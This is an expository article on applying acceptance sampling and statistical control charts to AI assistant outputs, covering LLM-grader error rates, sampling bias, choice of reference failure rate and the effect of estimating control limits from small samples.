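Dodge and Romig assumed that inspection never overlooks a defect. Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini (2025), in *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors*, observe that the traditional standards make the same assumption, although researchers have long known that inspection errors make a plan worse at separating good batches from bad. The current edition of ISO 2859-1, the main international standard, has a clause on inspection errors, but it is less than a page long.

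Let $a$ be the probability that the grader fails a good output, and $b$ the probability that it passes a bad one. The company then sees not the true failure rate $p$ but an apparent rate

$$p' = (1-b)\,p + a\,(1-p)$$

Replacing $p$ with $p'$ in the acceptance formula gives the company's actual acceptance curve. The table shows the resulting values for the plan of 134 summaries with at most 3 failures.

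| Grader | Batches at 1% that pass | Batches at 5% that pass |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 95% | 9% |
| Fails 2% of good outputs | 43% | 1.5% |
| Overlooks 30% of failures | 98% | 31% |
| Both errors | 52% | 7% |

A grader that wrongly fails just 2% of good outputs can make the company reject more than half of the batches it meant to accept. In a batch at the acceptable level, 99% of the summaries are good, so the grader's errors on them produce more apparent failures than the real failures do, and the apparent failure rate is 2.98%. The effect is greatest for zero-failure plans. If the grader wrongly fails 1% of good outputs, a batch with no real failures would pass the 299-output plan only 5% of the time. *Investigating design of zero acceptance number single sampling plans with inspection errors* (Chattinnawat, 2013) likewise found that errors of 1% sharply reduce the probability of acceptance.

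Language models used as graders can have error rates at least this large. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that a GPT-5.4 judge had a sensitivity of 87.1% (the share of positive cases it detects) and a specificity of 96.8% (the share of negative cases it clears). The judge was deciding whether two reviewers had made the same criticism, so these figures may not carry over to summaries. If they did, the plan would accept about 21% of batches at the 1% level.

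Missed failures can be worse. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language-model judge that monitored agents handling customers' transactions and detected only about a fifth of the failure patterns. If a grader caught one bad summary in five and made no other mistakes, a batch with a 5% failure rate would look like one with a 1% rate and pass 95% of the time. The paper points out that a judged failure rate of zero from such a grader puts no upper bound on the true rate.

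If the company knows $a$ and $b$, it can correct for them. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves the formula for the true rate, which gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after a paper of 1978:

$$\hat p = \frac{\hat p' - a}{1 - a - b}$$

where $\hat p'$ is the failure rate that the grader reports. Alternatively, the company can leave the grades alone and move the standard. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does this when it tests a model's failure rate against a limit with an imperfect judge. With $a = 2\%$ and $b = 30\%$, the quality levels of 1% and 5% become apparent rates of 2.68% and 5.4%. These are much closer together relative to their size, so the company needs a sample of about 435, with at most 17 apparent failures, to keep both risks within their limits. The grader's errors have more than tripled the work.

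The correction depends on good estimates of $a$ and $b$, which require people to check the grader's verdicts. If they examine 100 good summaries and find that the grader failed two of them, the 95% confidence interval for $a$ runs from 0.2% to 7%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of recommendations that do not exist in a catalogue, the specificity for one catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. The judge's error rate also varied from 2.3% on a film catalogue to 21.8% on Amazon products, so error rates measured on one kind of material may be wrong for another. The company most needs the correction when the judge is poor, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that corrected estimates can degrade sharply as the judge gets worse.

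Using several graders helps if their mistakes are independent. With three graders who each have $a = 2\%$ and $b = 30\%$, the plan accepts 97% of batches at 1% and 21% of those at 5% if the majority decides each summary. If all three must approve a summary for it to pass, the plan accepts only 2% of batches at 1%. Maisano and colleagues also found that majority voting is robust and that requiring unanimity is far too severe unless errors are very rare. Three runs of the same language model are unlikely to be independent, though, and a majority vote is no better than a single grader if all the graders miss the same errors.

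### When the sample doesn't match the batch

The binomial formula also assumes a random sample. Suppose 60% of the support cases in a batch are short, with a failure rate of 1%, and 40% are long, with a failure rate of 11%. The failure rate for the whole batch is then 5%. If staff choose cases that are quick to read, and only 5% of the cases they sample are long, the failure rate in the sample is about 1.5%. The batch then passes 86% of the time, compared with 9% under random sampling.

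Dodge and Romig advised avoiding batches whose parts may differ in quality or, failing that, sampling each part in proportion to its size. Proportional sampling is easy for the summaries because all 10,000 already exist and the company can draw from the full list. It is much harder before a release, when testers have to guess the prompt mix, and a larger sample won't correct a wrong guess. *CARE* (2026) describes an inspection system for customer-service agents that keeps separate denominators for ongoing checks and for checks of a selected market or user group, so that nobody mistakes the failure rate in one market or group for the overall rate.

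Clustered failures reduce the information in a sample. Suppose each support case has five summaries for different readers, and if the model fails on one summary of a case, it fails on all five. To save reading time, the company grades all five summaries of 27 cases, 135 in all. This gives it only 27 independent observations, and a single bad case produces five failures, enough to reject the batch. The plan accepts only 76% of batches with a 1% failure rate but 25% of those with a 5% failure rate, so the risks of rejecting a good batch and accepting a bad one are both far higher than the company planned. More generally, for groups of $m$ outputs whose results have correlation $\rho$, a sample of $n$ carries roughly as much information as $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent outputs.

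Drawing single summaries at random from the full list avoids this problem, even if failures in the batch are clustered, because each draw is equally likely to pick any summary. Klie and colleagues similarly say that an inspector of labelled text should sample whole sentences as the unit, since labels within a sentence depend on each other.

Drawing summaries at random doesn't help when a whole batch shares a cause of failure and the company wants to judge the model that wrote the batch. *A transport-only null model for apparent heterogeneity in diffusively dosed organoid arrays* (2026) works through the equivalent problem for laboratory-grown tissue. In the organoid model, enlarging a batch removes sampling noise but not the risk from whatever the batch has in common. If the summaries all came from one afternoon when the model had a faulty prompt, the company could grade every one and still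 learn little about other afternoons.

### What an accepted batch tells the company

A consumer's risk of 10% means that a bad batch has a 10% chance of passing. The share of accepted batches that are bad also depends on how many bad batches arrive. If one batch in five is at 5% and the rest are at 1%, about 2% of accepted batches will be bad. If four in five are at 5%, that share rises to 28%, even though the plan and its risks are the same. *Plans for acceptance sampling by attributes when observations are destructive* (2025) notes that some Bayesian plans instead limit the probability that an accepted batch is bad, but the company must then supply a prior estimate of how often batches are bad, so the plan again depends on an estimated reference.

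Acceptance also covers only what the company sampled. If the company passes a model release on Monday and the supplier updates the model on Thursday, the sample is weak evidence about Friday's answers. To detect a later change, the company needs a control chart, or a long series of batches with rules that connect them.

ISO 2859-1 has rules for changing how strictly batches are inspected. According to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, an inspector moves from normal to tightened inspection once two batches fail within a run of five or fewer, and returns to normal after five passes in a row. If five batches fail under tightened inspection, sampling stops. After a good record, the inspector can move to reduced inspection, which ends when a batch fails. These rules can catch changes that sampling a single batch would probably miss. With the 134-summary plan, a batch with 2% defective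 summaries passes 72% of the time, but the chance that at least two of five such batches fail is 43%.

The third edition of ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) adds a procedure for skipping some batches when quality stays high. It applies to a continuing series from one producer using one production process. A model update arguably starts a new process. If so, the old model's good record shouldn't justify lighter inspection of the new one. ISO 2859-2, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020), is a better fit for a one-off decision such as a release, since it covers isolated batches and therefore has no switching rules.

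There is little sign that AI developers use acceptance sampling. tianpan.co's *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output* (2026) proposes it for the code, documents and support replies that AI agents produce, and claims that almost nobody in AI engineering has adopted it. That claim is a blogger's impression, but it is consistent with the research. Klie and colleagues believed they were the first to study acceptance sampling for data annotation, and they tested it only in simulation.

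### Deming's objection

The statistician W. Edwards Deming told manufacturers to stop depending on inspection for quality. By the time an inspector finds a defect, the factory has already made it and paid for it, and rejecting the batch does not fix the cause.

Deming also had a stronger, statistical argument. Suppose each summary fails independently with a constant probability of 3%. Batches of 10,000 will then contain about 300 failures, give or take 17, so they are practically identical. The plan still rejects 57% of them. The summaries outside the sample are no worse in the rejected batches than in the accepted ones, because the samples differ only by chance. For a stable process, Deming recommended inspecting everything if the failure rate is above the cost of checking one item divided by the cost of letting a bad one through, and inspecting nothing if it is below. If a check costs 2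 dollars and a bad summary costs 50, the break-even rate is 4%, so at 3% the company should publish without inspection.

This is right if the process is stable and the company knows its failure rate. A company with a new model doesn't know the failure rate or whether the process is stable. The rate may be 1% or 5%, and grading 134 summaries will usually show which. The case for sampling is therefore strongest for first batches and new releases, and weakens as a stable record builds up.

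Defenders of routine sampling also reply that it does act on the causes of defects, because rejection costs the supplier money. Dodge and Romig reported that full inspection of rejected batches had pushed factories to control their processes, though they gave no figures. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999), the previous edition of ISO 2859-1, defined its purpose as influencing the supplier through the "economic and psychological pressure of lot non-acceptance". This pressure works only if the supplier loses something when a batch fails. If a company pays for every summary its supplier's model writes, good or bad, the company bears the whole cost of rejection unless its contract says otherwise.

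## Where a reference can come from and what each source treats as normal

To run a control chart on its assistant, the company needs a figure for the normal failure rate. It could get one from the data it used to develop the assistant, tests before release, past production, the approved model itself, or a promise to customers. "Normal" means something different for each source, so the same day's failure rate can be normal by one and abnormal by another, even if every estimate is accurate.

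Much of the disagreement comes from the prompt mix. Suppose that 75% of the assistant's requests are simple and fail 2% of the time, and 25% are hard and fail 10% of the time. The overall failure rate is then 4%. The same assistant would fail 6% of the time if half of its requests were hard, and 2.8% of the time if only a tenth were.

### Training data

Training data already comes with correct answers, but treating the model's error rate on that data as normal makes the control limits too tight. Training adjusts the model to reduce its errors on those particular examples, including the part of each error that is only noise. Fitting that noise doesn't help on new data, where the noise is different, and usually does harm. The model therefore fits its training data better than new data, and ordinary results will look bad from the first day.

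In *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (2019), Barber, Candès and colleagues demonstrated this with linear regressions on 100 simulated observations. They used the errors on those observations to set a range that should have contained 90% of new results. As they added predictors, the share of new results inside the range fell far below 90%. With 100 or more predictors it was zero, because the regression reproduced its training data exactly and the range had no width. Ranges based on errors for observations left out of the fitting contained about 90% of new results throughout.

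For least squares, the size of the effect follows from standard theory. With $n$ observations, $d$ normally distributed predictors (fewer than $n-1$) and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared errors are

$$\text{training data: } \sigma^2\left(1-\frac{d}{n}\right) \qquad \text{new data: } \sigma^2\left(1+\frac{d}{n-d-1}\right)$$

With 100 observations and 50 predictors, the expected squared error is $0.5\sigma^2$ on the training data and $2.02\sigma^2$ on new data, so a typical error is twice as large on new data. A limit based on training errors and meant to flag 10% of ordinary cases would flag about 41% of new ones.

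Classifiers have the same problem. In an example from *Calibrating Black Box Classification Models through the Thresholding Method* (2017), the training errors stayed below the permitted level at every threshold, which wrongly suggested that the model could safely classify every point. A held-out set revealed the overfitting.

A company that buys its model usually can't see the training data, but it can make the same mistake with any data it used to develop the assistant. Suppose it writes 20 versions of the assistant's instructions, grades 400 responses from each, and keeps the version with the fewest failures. If all 20 versions really fail 4% of the time, the best will have about 9 failures (2.3%) by luck alone. A three-sigma chart based on those 9 failures raises an alarm at 18, and a daily sample of 400 responses will have at least that many on about a third of ordinary days.

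Training data can also hide deviations because they may be out of date. *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors* (Zhang, Bui and Apley, 2020) presents a control chart for deployed models, with its centre and limit both set on later data that were not used to fit the model. If the process has changed since training, centring the chart on the training data makes the limit too wide and the chart less sensitive.

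Software vendors also advise against using training data as the reference. Evidently AI's *How to choose a reference dataset in ML monitoring* accepts training data for checks such as the type and range of each input but prefers held-out data for detecting drift. NannyML's *Why Relying on Training Data for ML Monitoring Can Trick You* and *There's Data Drift, But Does It Matter?* both show more alerts when the reference is training data than when it is test data. These are small demonstrations by a company that sells monitoring software, so they are better evidence of what practitioners do than of the effect's size. Naveed and colleagues found that the evidence on monitoring generative AI comes mainly from vendors' claims and other informal sources.

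### Held-out data and pre-release tests

Researchers routinely keep the reference separate from the training data to avoid overfitting. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared methods for detecting changes in a model's inputs. For their experiments on handwritten digits, they trained on 50,000 images, then tested for a change by comparing two other sets of up to 10,000 images.

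A team can't train the model on data it holds out, and it must hold out a lot to keep false alarms rare. In *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts*, Wu and Apley (2025) simulated a chart with 2,000 data points, using half to fit the model and half to set the limit. They aimed for false alarms on 0.1% of observations and got more than 6%. This is partly because only one in a thousand ordinary results should exceed such a limit, so with 1,000 held-out points the limit depends on one or two extreme values. Wu and Apley say this approach generally needs at least 10,000 held-out points.

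They kept the rate close to 0.1% without a separate held-out set. Their method repeatedly refits the model to random resamples of the data and sets the limit from the points that each resample leaves out. Barber and colleagues' jackknife+ also refits the model once for each observation, leaving that observation out. A company that can't retrain its supplier's model can't use either method.

For the assistant, the equivalent of held-out data is a pre-release evaluation on prompts that nobody used in development. Normal then means whatever the assistant does on the prompts the testers chose. If only a tenth of those prompts are hard, the evaluation gives a failure rate of 2.8%. The chart then raises an alarm at 22 failures and gives a false alarm about every 12 days. If the testers make half of the prompts hard to find weaknesses, the evaluation gives 6%. As with the earlier 6% reference, a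 doubling of the real rate from 4% to 8% will then raise an alarm on only 11.7% of days. Both evaluations measure the assistant correctly on their own prompts, but neither has the mix of prompts it will get in use.

A reference sample can cause false alarms and missed anomalies at the same time. *Statistical process monitoring of artificial neural networks* (2022) describes an experiment with a network trained to distinguish phrases. The reference samples failed to cover most of the regions where ordinary test data lay, and anomalous data often overlapped with the reference samples. Larger reference samples might have covered more of the ordinary data, but they made the anomalies harder to detect.

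### A fixed window of early production

Once the assistant is in use, the company can grade real responses. A month of them, cleaned up as in Phase I, gives a reference with a real mix of prompts. Normal then means whatever the assistant did for that month's users, including any fault it has had since launch. If the first users were enthusiasts with easy questions, false alarms will become more common as other people arrive.

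NannyML recommends using the test set as the reference for a new model and a production period of good performance for an established one. Choosing a production period needs care because some periods look good by chance. Suppose the assistant fails 4% of the time all year, and the company picks the best of 52 weeks as its reference. That week's failure rate will be about 3.2% on average, and the chart will then raise a false alarm about once a month instead of once in 294 days. It is safer to choose a period in which nobody can find a fault than to choose one for its good figures.

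The main advantage of a fixed window is that it can reveal slow deterioration. Because the reference doesn't move, small daily changes add up until the chart detects them. Zhang and colleagues likewise keep the model they monitor fixed, rather than updating it continually, to make small and gradual changes easier to detect.

### A rolling window of recent production

Many teams prefer a reference that stays up to date. With a 28-day rolling window, the company recalculates the normal failure rate every day from the previous 28 days. This treats recent behaviour as normal, whatever it was, so a slow deterioration can continue almost unnoticed.

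Suppose the failure rate rises by $s$ percentage points a day. The days in a window of $W$ days that ends yesterday are on average $(W+1)/2$ days old, so once the whole window lies within the rise, the reference trails today's rate by

$$s\,\frac{W+1}{2}$$

If the failure rate starts at 4% and rises by 0.05 points a day, a 28-day reference trails it by a constant 0.7 points. The standard error of the daily rate is about one point, and an alarm requires a gap of three standard errors. After 80 days the failure rate has doubled to 8%, but the reference has risen to 7.3%, so the gap is still well below the alarm threshold.

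With a reference fixed at 4%, the gap reaches three standard errors, or 2.9 points, after about 59 days. The next table compares the chance of an alarm on different days, ignoring sampling error in the references.

| Day | True failure rate | Rolling reference | Chance of an alarm, rolling | Chance of an alarm, fixed at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 4.3% | 2% | 5% |
| 40 | 6% | 5.3% | 2% | 23% |
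| 60 | 7% | 6.3% | 2% | 53% |
| 80 | 8% | 7.3% | 1% | 79% |

Over the 80 days, the rolling reference produces about one alarm on average. The following days will probably be within the limits, so staff could easily dismiss the alarm as false. The fixed reference produces about 24 alarms. Because of day-to-day variation, the first usually comes well before day 59, typically around day 25.

With a 28-day rolling reference, a steady rise puts the average day over the limit only if it is faster than about 0.2 points a day. A longer window lags further behind current values, so it can catch slower rises, but it also takes longer to adjust after a legitimate change.

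The chart also stops flagging sudden changes after a while. If a bad update doubles the failure rate overnight, from 4% to 8%, the chart will probably raise an alarm on the first day or two. But after two weeks, half of the window is days at 8%, so the reference is 6% and the chart misses most bad days. After four weeks, the reference is 8% and the alarms have stopped, even though nobody has fixed the problem.

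### Seasonal changes and the case for two windows

A fixed reference does worse than a rolling one when the requests change temporarily but the model stays the same. Suppose that for 60 days around the holidays half of the requests are hard, so the failure rate rises to 6%. A chart with a fixed reference of 4% raises an alarm on 23% of those days, or about 14 times over the season. A 28-day rolling reference raises about two alarms, nearly always in the first few weeks.

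*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports an experiment with the same pattern. A detector with a frozen reference checked 45 sets of data, none of which contained a fault, and raised an alarm on 29 of them. It raised no alarms on the 15 sets where demand matched the reference, and 29 on the 30 sets in the two groups where demand differed. The paper treats these alarms as correct because the detector's job was to request an update when conditions no longer resembled the reference. If its job had been to detect faults, all 29 would have been false alarms, a rate of 64%.

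The rolling reference also has a problem when the season ends, because its window is still full of days at 6%. If a bad update then doubles the rate from its usual 4% to 8%, the chart probably won't show it as unusual. Evidently AI suggests using several reference windows to capture seasonal patterns, and the company could compare each December with the previous one. But this requires year-old data from much the same system, and a company whose supplier updates the model every few weeks won't have that.

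Running both a fixed and a rolling reference gives more information than either alone. A sudden deterioration from the original state usually raises alarms on both charts. If only the chart with the fixed reference raises them, the change was gradual, or it happened long enough ago that the rolling window now treats it as normal. The change may also be seasonal, so someone needs to look at the requests before attributing it to the model.

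An alarm from the rolling reference alone suggests that the assistant improved and then suddenly lost the improvement. In the earlier example of an improvement to 1%, a later return to 4% looks normal against the fixed reference, but a day at 4% raises an alarm about 96% of the time against a rolling reference of 1%. The company still has to decide when to replace the fixed reference, and it shouldn't automate that decision with the rolling window.

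### A copy of the approved model

Production windows reflect the behaviour of both the model and its users. To separate them, the company can keep a copy of the model version it approved, send it the prompts the live assistant receives, and compare the two failure rates with a test that allows for random variation in the answers. On a holiday when half the requests are hard, both versions will fail about 6% of the time, so the difference will stay near zero.

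This reference treats as normal what the approved version would have done with today's requests. It causes false alarms if the two versions work under different conditions, for example if the live assistant can read a customer's earlier messages and the approved version can't. It hides anything that affects both versions equally, such as a stricter grader, a broken search tool they share, or a fault that was already there at approval. Grading both sets of answers also doubles the grading work, and the comparison ends if the supplier withdraws the approved version.

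### A stipulated standard

A company can also decide what failure rate is acceptable, as it did for the batch of summaries, and use that figure as the reference. The figure may come from a contract, from the harm that failures cause, or from the performance of the staff the assistant replaced. Evidently AI points out that teams can set many test conditions by hand, without reference data.

A standard treats any performance that meets it as normal. If it is stricter than the assistant's usual performance, like the promised 2% discussed earlier, it causes constant alarms. If it is looser, say 6%, the assistant can get worse, going from 4% to 5.9%, without breaching it. Someone who wants to detect changes would count that as a missed deviation, but someone who only wants to know whether customers are getting what the company promised would not.

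The standard also has to apply to something that customers care about. Naveed and colleagues give the example of a recommendation model whose offline accuracy stays stable while users become less satisfied. A standard for offline accuracy would miss this problem.

### References that depend on the request

A conditional reference predicts the normal result for each kind of request. Medicine has used the same idea, because more patients will die under a surgeon who accepts sicker ones, even if every operation goes as well as it could. A risk-adjusted chart compares each patient's outcome with the risk a statistical model predicts for that patient. Wu and Apley, citing Steiner and co-authors (2000), describe this as monitoring the risk model's residuals, the differences between outcomes and predictions.

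If request $i$ normally fails with probability $p_i$, and failures are independent, the upper control limit for a day's failures becomes

$$\sum_i p_i + 3\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}$$

On an ordinary day with 300 simple requests and 100 hard ones, the expected number of failures is 16, and the chart raises an alarm at 28, as before. On a day in the holiday season with 200 of each, the expected number is 24, and the alarm comes at 39. False alarms are therefore rare in both seasons.

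A conditional reference can also reveal a deterioration that the total hides. Suppose hard requests fall to a tenth of the total while an update makes the model worse, so that simple requests now fail 3% of the time and hard ones 13%. The overall failure rate is still 4%, so no chart of the total will show a change. But at the earlier failure rates, this easier mix of requests would produce only 11.2 failures a day instead of 16. The difference is about 1.5 standard deviations, which a CUSUM would detect in about six days.

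The CUSUM can even update after each response. Using the general formula from earlier, let the reference be a failure probability of $p_i$ and the feared state be a doubling of the odds of failure. The step is then

$$\ln\frac{2}{1+p_i} \text{ for a failure} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln\frac{1}{1+p_i} \text{ for a success}$$

A failure adds 0.67 to the total on a simple request and 0.60 on a hard one. A success subtracts 0.02 on a simple request and 0.10 on a hard one, because success on a hard request is better evidence that the model is sound.

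In *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, Cobb and Van Looveren (2022) extend the idea from a single rate to whole distributions. In their example, a batch of night-time images from a wildlife camera may contain only wolves and owls, even though the reference sample also includes daytime animals. A daytime batch, however, shouldn't contain owls. They test only for differences that a change of context, such as the time of day, can't explain. They say that teams commonly deal with unwanted alarms by making the detector less sensitive, which also makes it worse at detecting the changes that matter.

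The choice of context determines which problems a conditional reference hides. Suppose the company conditions on the length of the response, and longer responses normally fail more often. If an update makes the assistant ramble, the reference will predict more failures, and the company will count them as normal. Conditioning only on features of the request avoids this, as long as the system that sorts requests doesn't change. The method also needs past examples of every kind of request it covers. If customers start asking the assistant about a new product, the company has no normal failure rate for those questions.

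### Matching the reference to the question

On a holiday, half of the requests might be hard and the failure rate might be 6%, when the company has promised at most 5%. The unchanged model no longer meets that promise because people are using it differently. The company would need more than one reference to learn all of this.

| Question | What to measure | Reference | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
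| Has the model changed? | Failures of the live model on today's prompts | A copy of the approved model on the same prompts or, without a copy, a conditional reference | Faults that were there at approval |
| Has its use changed? | The prompt mix | A fixed window for gradual changes, a rolling window for sudden ones | Changes within one kind of request |
| Is it still good enough? | The failure rate that customers experience | A stipulated standard | Deterioration that stays within the standard |

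## Errors from a small, contaminated or dependent reference sample

A company can choose the right kind of reference and still estimate it wrongly. It may have graded too few responses, or included days when something was broken. The responses may also resemble each other, and so provide less information than the same number of independent responses.

### How many responses a reference needs

Suppose the company grades 500 responses to set its reference, and the assistant's true failure rate is 4%. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate, is

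$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04 \times 0.96}{500}} = 0.0088$$

or 0.88 percentage points. About 15% of such samples give an estimate of 3% or lower, and another 15% give 5% or higher. The table shows what happens to the three-sigma chart across the range of possible samples.

| Failures among the 500 | Samples with this many or fewer | Alarm at | False alarms at the true 4% | Days at 8% that raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
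| 14 | 10% | 22 failures | one in 12 days | 98% |
| 17 | 29% | 25 failures | one in 50 days | 92% |
| 20 | 56% | 28 failures | one in 294 days | 79% |
| 23 | 79% | 31 failures | one in 2,400 days | 60% |
| 26 | 93% | 35 failures | one in 59,000 days | 32% |

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a standard error of 0.25 points takes about 6,100 responses, or 15 days of grading. Even then, an estimate one standard error too low gives a false alarm every 157 days, and one that is equally too high gives one every 1,140 days. (The effect is smaller on a chart with two limits.)

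Rare failures need far larger samples. Suppose the company also counts severe failures, which occur once in 1,000 responses. About 61% of samples of 500 contain none, and these samples give an estimated rate and a three-sigma limit of zero. The chart then raises an alarm on any day with a severe failure, which is a third of ordinary days. *The Unconditional Performance of Control Charts for Zero-Inflated Processes with Estimated Parameters* (2024) reports simulations of processes with an excess of zero counts. In almost every case, a reliable chart needed more than 1,000 reference observations, and sometimes 5,000 weren't enough.

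### The average chart and the company's own chart

Statisticians distinguish between two false alarm rates. The conditional rate is the false alarm rate of a chart built from a particular reference sample. The unconditional rate is the average of the conditional rates over all the reference samples the company might have drawn.

With 500 reference responses, the unconditional false-alarm rate is 2.9% a day, or one false alarm every 34 days. This is nearly nine times the intended rate of one every 294 days. More than half of the possible charts have a rate at or below the intended one, but a minority with very low limits produce most of the false alarms.

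Averaging the run lengths gives the opposite impression. A few charts have limits so high that they would run for millions of days without a false alarm, which pushes the mean run length above 100,000 days. A company that checked only this average could be satisfied with its method even if its own chart raised a false alarm every two weeks.

*Effects of parameter estimation on control chart properties* (Jensen, Jones-Farmer and colleagues, 2006) reviewed the research on this problem and noted that many studies of control charts assume the in-control values are known. *Performance Analysis of Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts When Parameters Are Estimated* (Jones, Champ and Rigdon, 2001) found that estimating these values can make false alarms much more frequent, yet make the chart less sensitive to real changes.

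Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, simulated CUSUM charts designed to have an in-control average run length of 100. When they estimated the mean and standard deviation from 50 past observations, more than a fifth of the charts had average run lengths below 50. Setting the limit so that the average over all reference samples was exactly 100 hardly changed the limit and made short run lengths slightly more common, because the very long ones had already inflated the average.

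For failure rates, *A Study on the Laney p′ Control Chart with Parameters Estimated* (2023) gives similar results. With a true rate of 5% and samples of 300, a correct chart has an average run length of 366. When the rate was estimated from 50 such samples, the average was a reasonable 336, but average run lengths varied between charts with a standard deviation of 128. Reducing that to 25 took 1,000 samples, or nearly three years of data at one sample a day.

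### Limits that allow for estimation error

Few companies can wait that long, so Gandy and Kvaløy suggest widening the limits enough to be fairly sure that the company's own chart meets its target. They calculate how much to widen them with a bootstrap, which simulates how reference samples vary by chance. A simplified version for the assistant has four steps.

1. The company finds 20 failures among its 500 reference responses, and provisionally treats 4% as the true rate.
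2. It simulates 1,000 reference samples of 500 responses from a system that fails 4% of the time, and estimates the rate from each.
3. For each simulated sample, it calculates how many standard deviations above the estimated mean the limit would have to be to keep false alarms to one in 294 days. A sample with 14 failures, for example, would need 4.8 instead of three.
4. It finds the multiple that is large enough for at least 90% of the simulated samples, which is again 4.8, and uses it for the real chart.

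The real chart raises an alarm at 35 failures instead of 28. The company can be about 90% confident that false alarms will be no more frequent than it intended, but the chart detects a doubled failure rate on only 32% of days instead of 79%. The next table shows how this loss in detection depends on the size of the reference sample, assuming that the estimate is 4%.

| Reference responses | Without adjustment, one chart in ten gives a false alarm at least every | With adjustment, alarm at | Days at 8% that raise an alarm |
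|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 12 days | 35 failures | 32% |
| 2,000 | 50 days | 31 failures | 60% |
| 12,000 | 157 days | 29 failures | 74% |

Researchers disagree about whether the slower detection is acceptable. Gandy and Kvaløy found that detection slowed only slightly. Does, Goedhart and Woodall (2020), in *On the Design of Control Charts with Guaranteed Conditional Performance*, strongly recommend such guarantees, partly because they consider the effect on detection minimal. *Controlling the EWMA $S^2$ control chart false alarm behavior* (2021), a study of charts for the variance, reports that guaranteeing a minimum conditional run length substantially slows detection.

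Much seems to depend on how large the reference sample is relative to each check. Gandy and Kvaløy's smallest reference sample was 50 times the size of a check. The assistant's 500 responses are only one and a quarter times the size, since each daily check uses 400. The adjustment has little downside for the company if it has a month of data, but with only 500 responses it would do better to grade more before relying on the chart. Faraz, Heuchenne and Saniga (2017) found in *The np Chart with Guaranteed In-control Average Run Lengths* that adjusting the limits isn't always necessary for counts of defective items.

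The bootstrap's reliability also depends on its assumptions about the data. The version above is parametric, because it simulates from a binomial distribution. A non-parametric bootstrap resamples the reference data. When Gandy and Kvaløy applied a parametric bootstrap that assumed normal data to exponential data, which are highly skewed, it failed to give the promised protection. The non-parametric bootstrap did well, especially with 500 past observations. They still prefer the parametric version for Shewhart charts, because the limits of these charts lie so far out in the tail that a small sample contains few values near them.

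A company that quotes such a guarantee should say what it covers. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) argues that a claim should specify, among other things, the chart, the size of the reference sample, the target and the probability of meeting it. For example, the claim "at most one false alarm in 294 days" omits the 10% chance that the chart will do worse.

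### Bootstrapped limits for a deployed model

Wu and Apley use a more elaborate bootstrap for models that a company trains itself. Their chart monitors the direction in which each new observation would move the model's parameters. While the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same, these movements should roughly cancel out, so sustained movement in one direction suggests that the relationship has changed.

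Refitting the model to random resamples, as described earlier, accounts for chance variation in the training sample. Each resample leaves out about 37% of the observations, and an inner loop draws simulated future data from these to account for ordinary variation after deployment. At each time step, the control limit is the value that only 0.1% of the simulations exceed.

Simulating data from the left-out observations would set the limit too high without a correction. There are fewer left-out observations than in the full sample, so their average is less stable and the simulated data vary too much. Wu and Apley derive a factor that removes the excess variance. In their first example, with 2,000 training observations, the formula implies that the variance would otherwise be about 25% too large in the long run.

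The method was also tested on a neural network that predicts the energy of two masses connected by springs. Over 8,000 simulated runs, the false alarm rate stayed close to or below the intended 0.1%. The older method, which sets the limit from held-out data, gave nearly 100 times the intended rate in one setting. Computing the new limits took 3.2 minutes without parallel processing, but the network had only a few thousand parameters, and refitting a large language model 50 times would take much longer.

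The 0.1% is an unconditional rate, so an individual company's chart could give considerably more false alarms. The method also assumes that observations are independent.

### Past faults in the reference sample

Suppose the company uses a month of production as its reference, and the assistant's search tool was down on three of the 30 days, raising the failure rate on those days to 12%. The month's average failure rate is then 4.8% instead of 4%, and the chart raises an alarm at 33 failures instead of 28. At that threshold, it detects a doubling from 4% to 8% on only 45% of days.

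Here the usual Phase I cleaning works well, because each of the three days has about 48 failures, far above even the inflated limit. The company should remove everything the outage affected, including any hours when the figures looked normal.

A milder fault that lasts longer is harder to find. If a faulty prompt template raises the failure rate to 6% for the second half of the month, the month's average is 5% and the limit is 33.1 failures a day. There is about a two-in-three chance that no day exceeds that limit, in which case the company would find no data to clean. Plotting the days in order would help, since the average rises from 16 failures a day to 24 halfway through the month.

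The opposite mistake is to delete every unusual result, which makes the data look cleaner but discards ordinary variation. If an analyst drops everything more than two standard deviations from the mean of a healthy, normally distributed measure, the remaining data have a standard deviation 12% too small. Three-sigma limits based on those data cut the in-control average run length from 370 to about 120. Repeating the procedure on the remaining data cuts the run length to about 73.

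Each day removed from the reference sample needs an identified cause that explains its failures. Something unusual happens on most days, so if staff look for excuses only on bad days, they will find some and set the reference failure rate too low. Reading the failed transcripts is a reasonable check. If the search tool was down for an hour but the failures were spread over the whole day, the outage doesn't explain them.

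Some contamination will probably remain, because staff won't find every cause. Does and colleagues suggest robust estimators, which a few extreme values barely affect. In the outage example, the median day still has 16 or 17 failures even if nobody removes the three bad days. On clean, normally distributed data, however, the median's standard error is about a quarter larger than the mean's.

Updating the estimates with new data during monitoring reduces estimation error but, like a rolling window, can let new faults into the reference. Capizzi and Masarotto proposed delaying each update so that the chart has time to detect a fault before the affected data enter the reference (described by Does and colleagues).

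### Responses that resemble each other

The calculations so far treat responses as independent, but responses to the same user or from the same template may be correlated, as may summaries of the same support case. If the 500 reference responses come from 100 users with five each, and results for the same user have a correlation of 0.5, the sample is about as precise as 167 independent responses. The standard error is then 1.5 points instead of 0.88.

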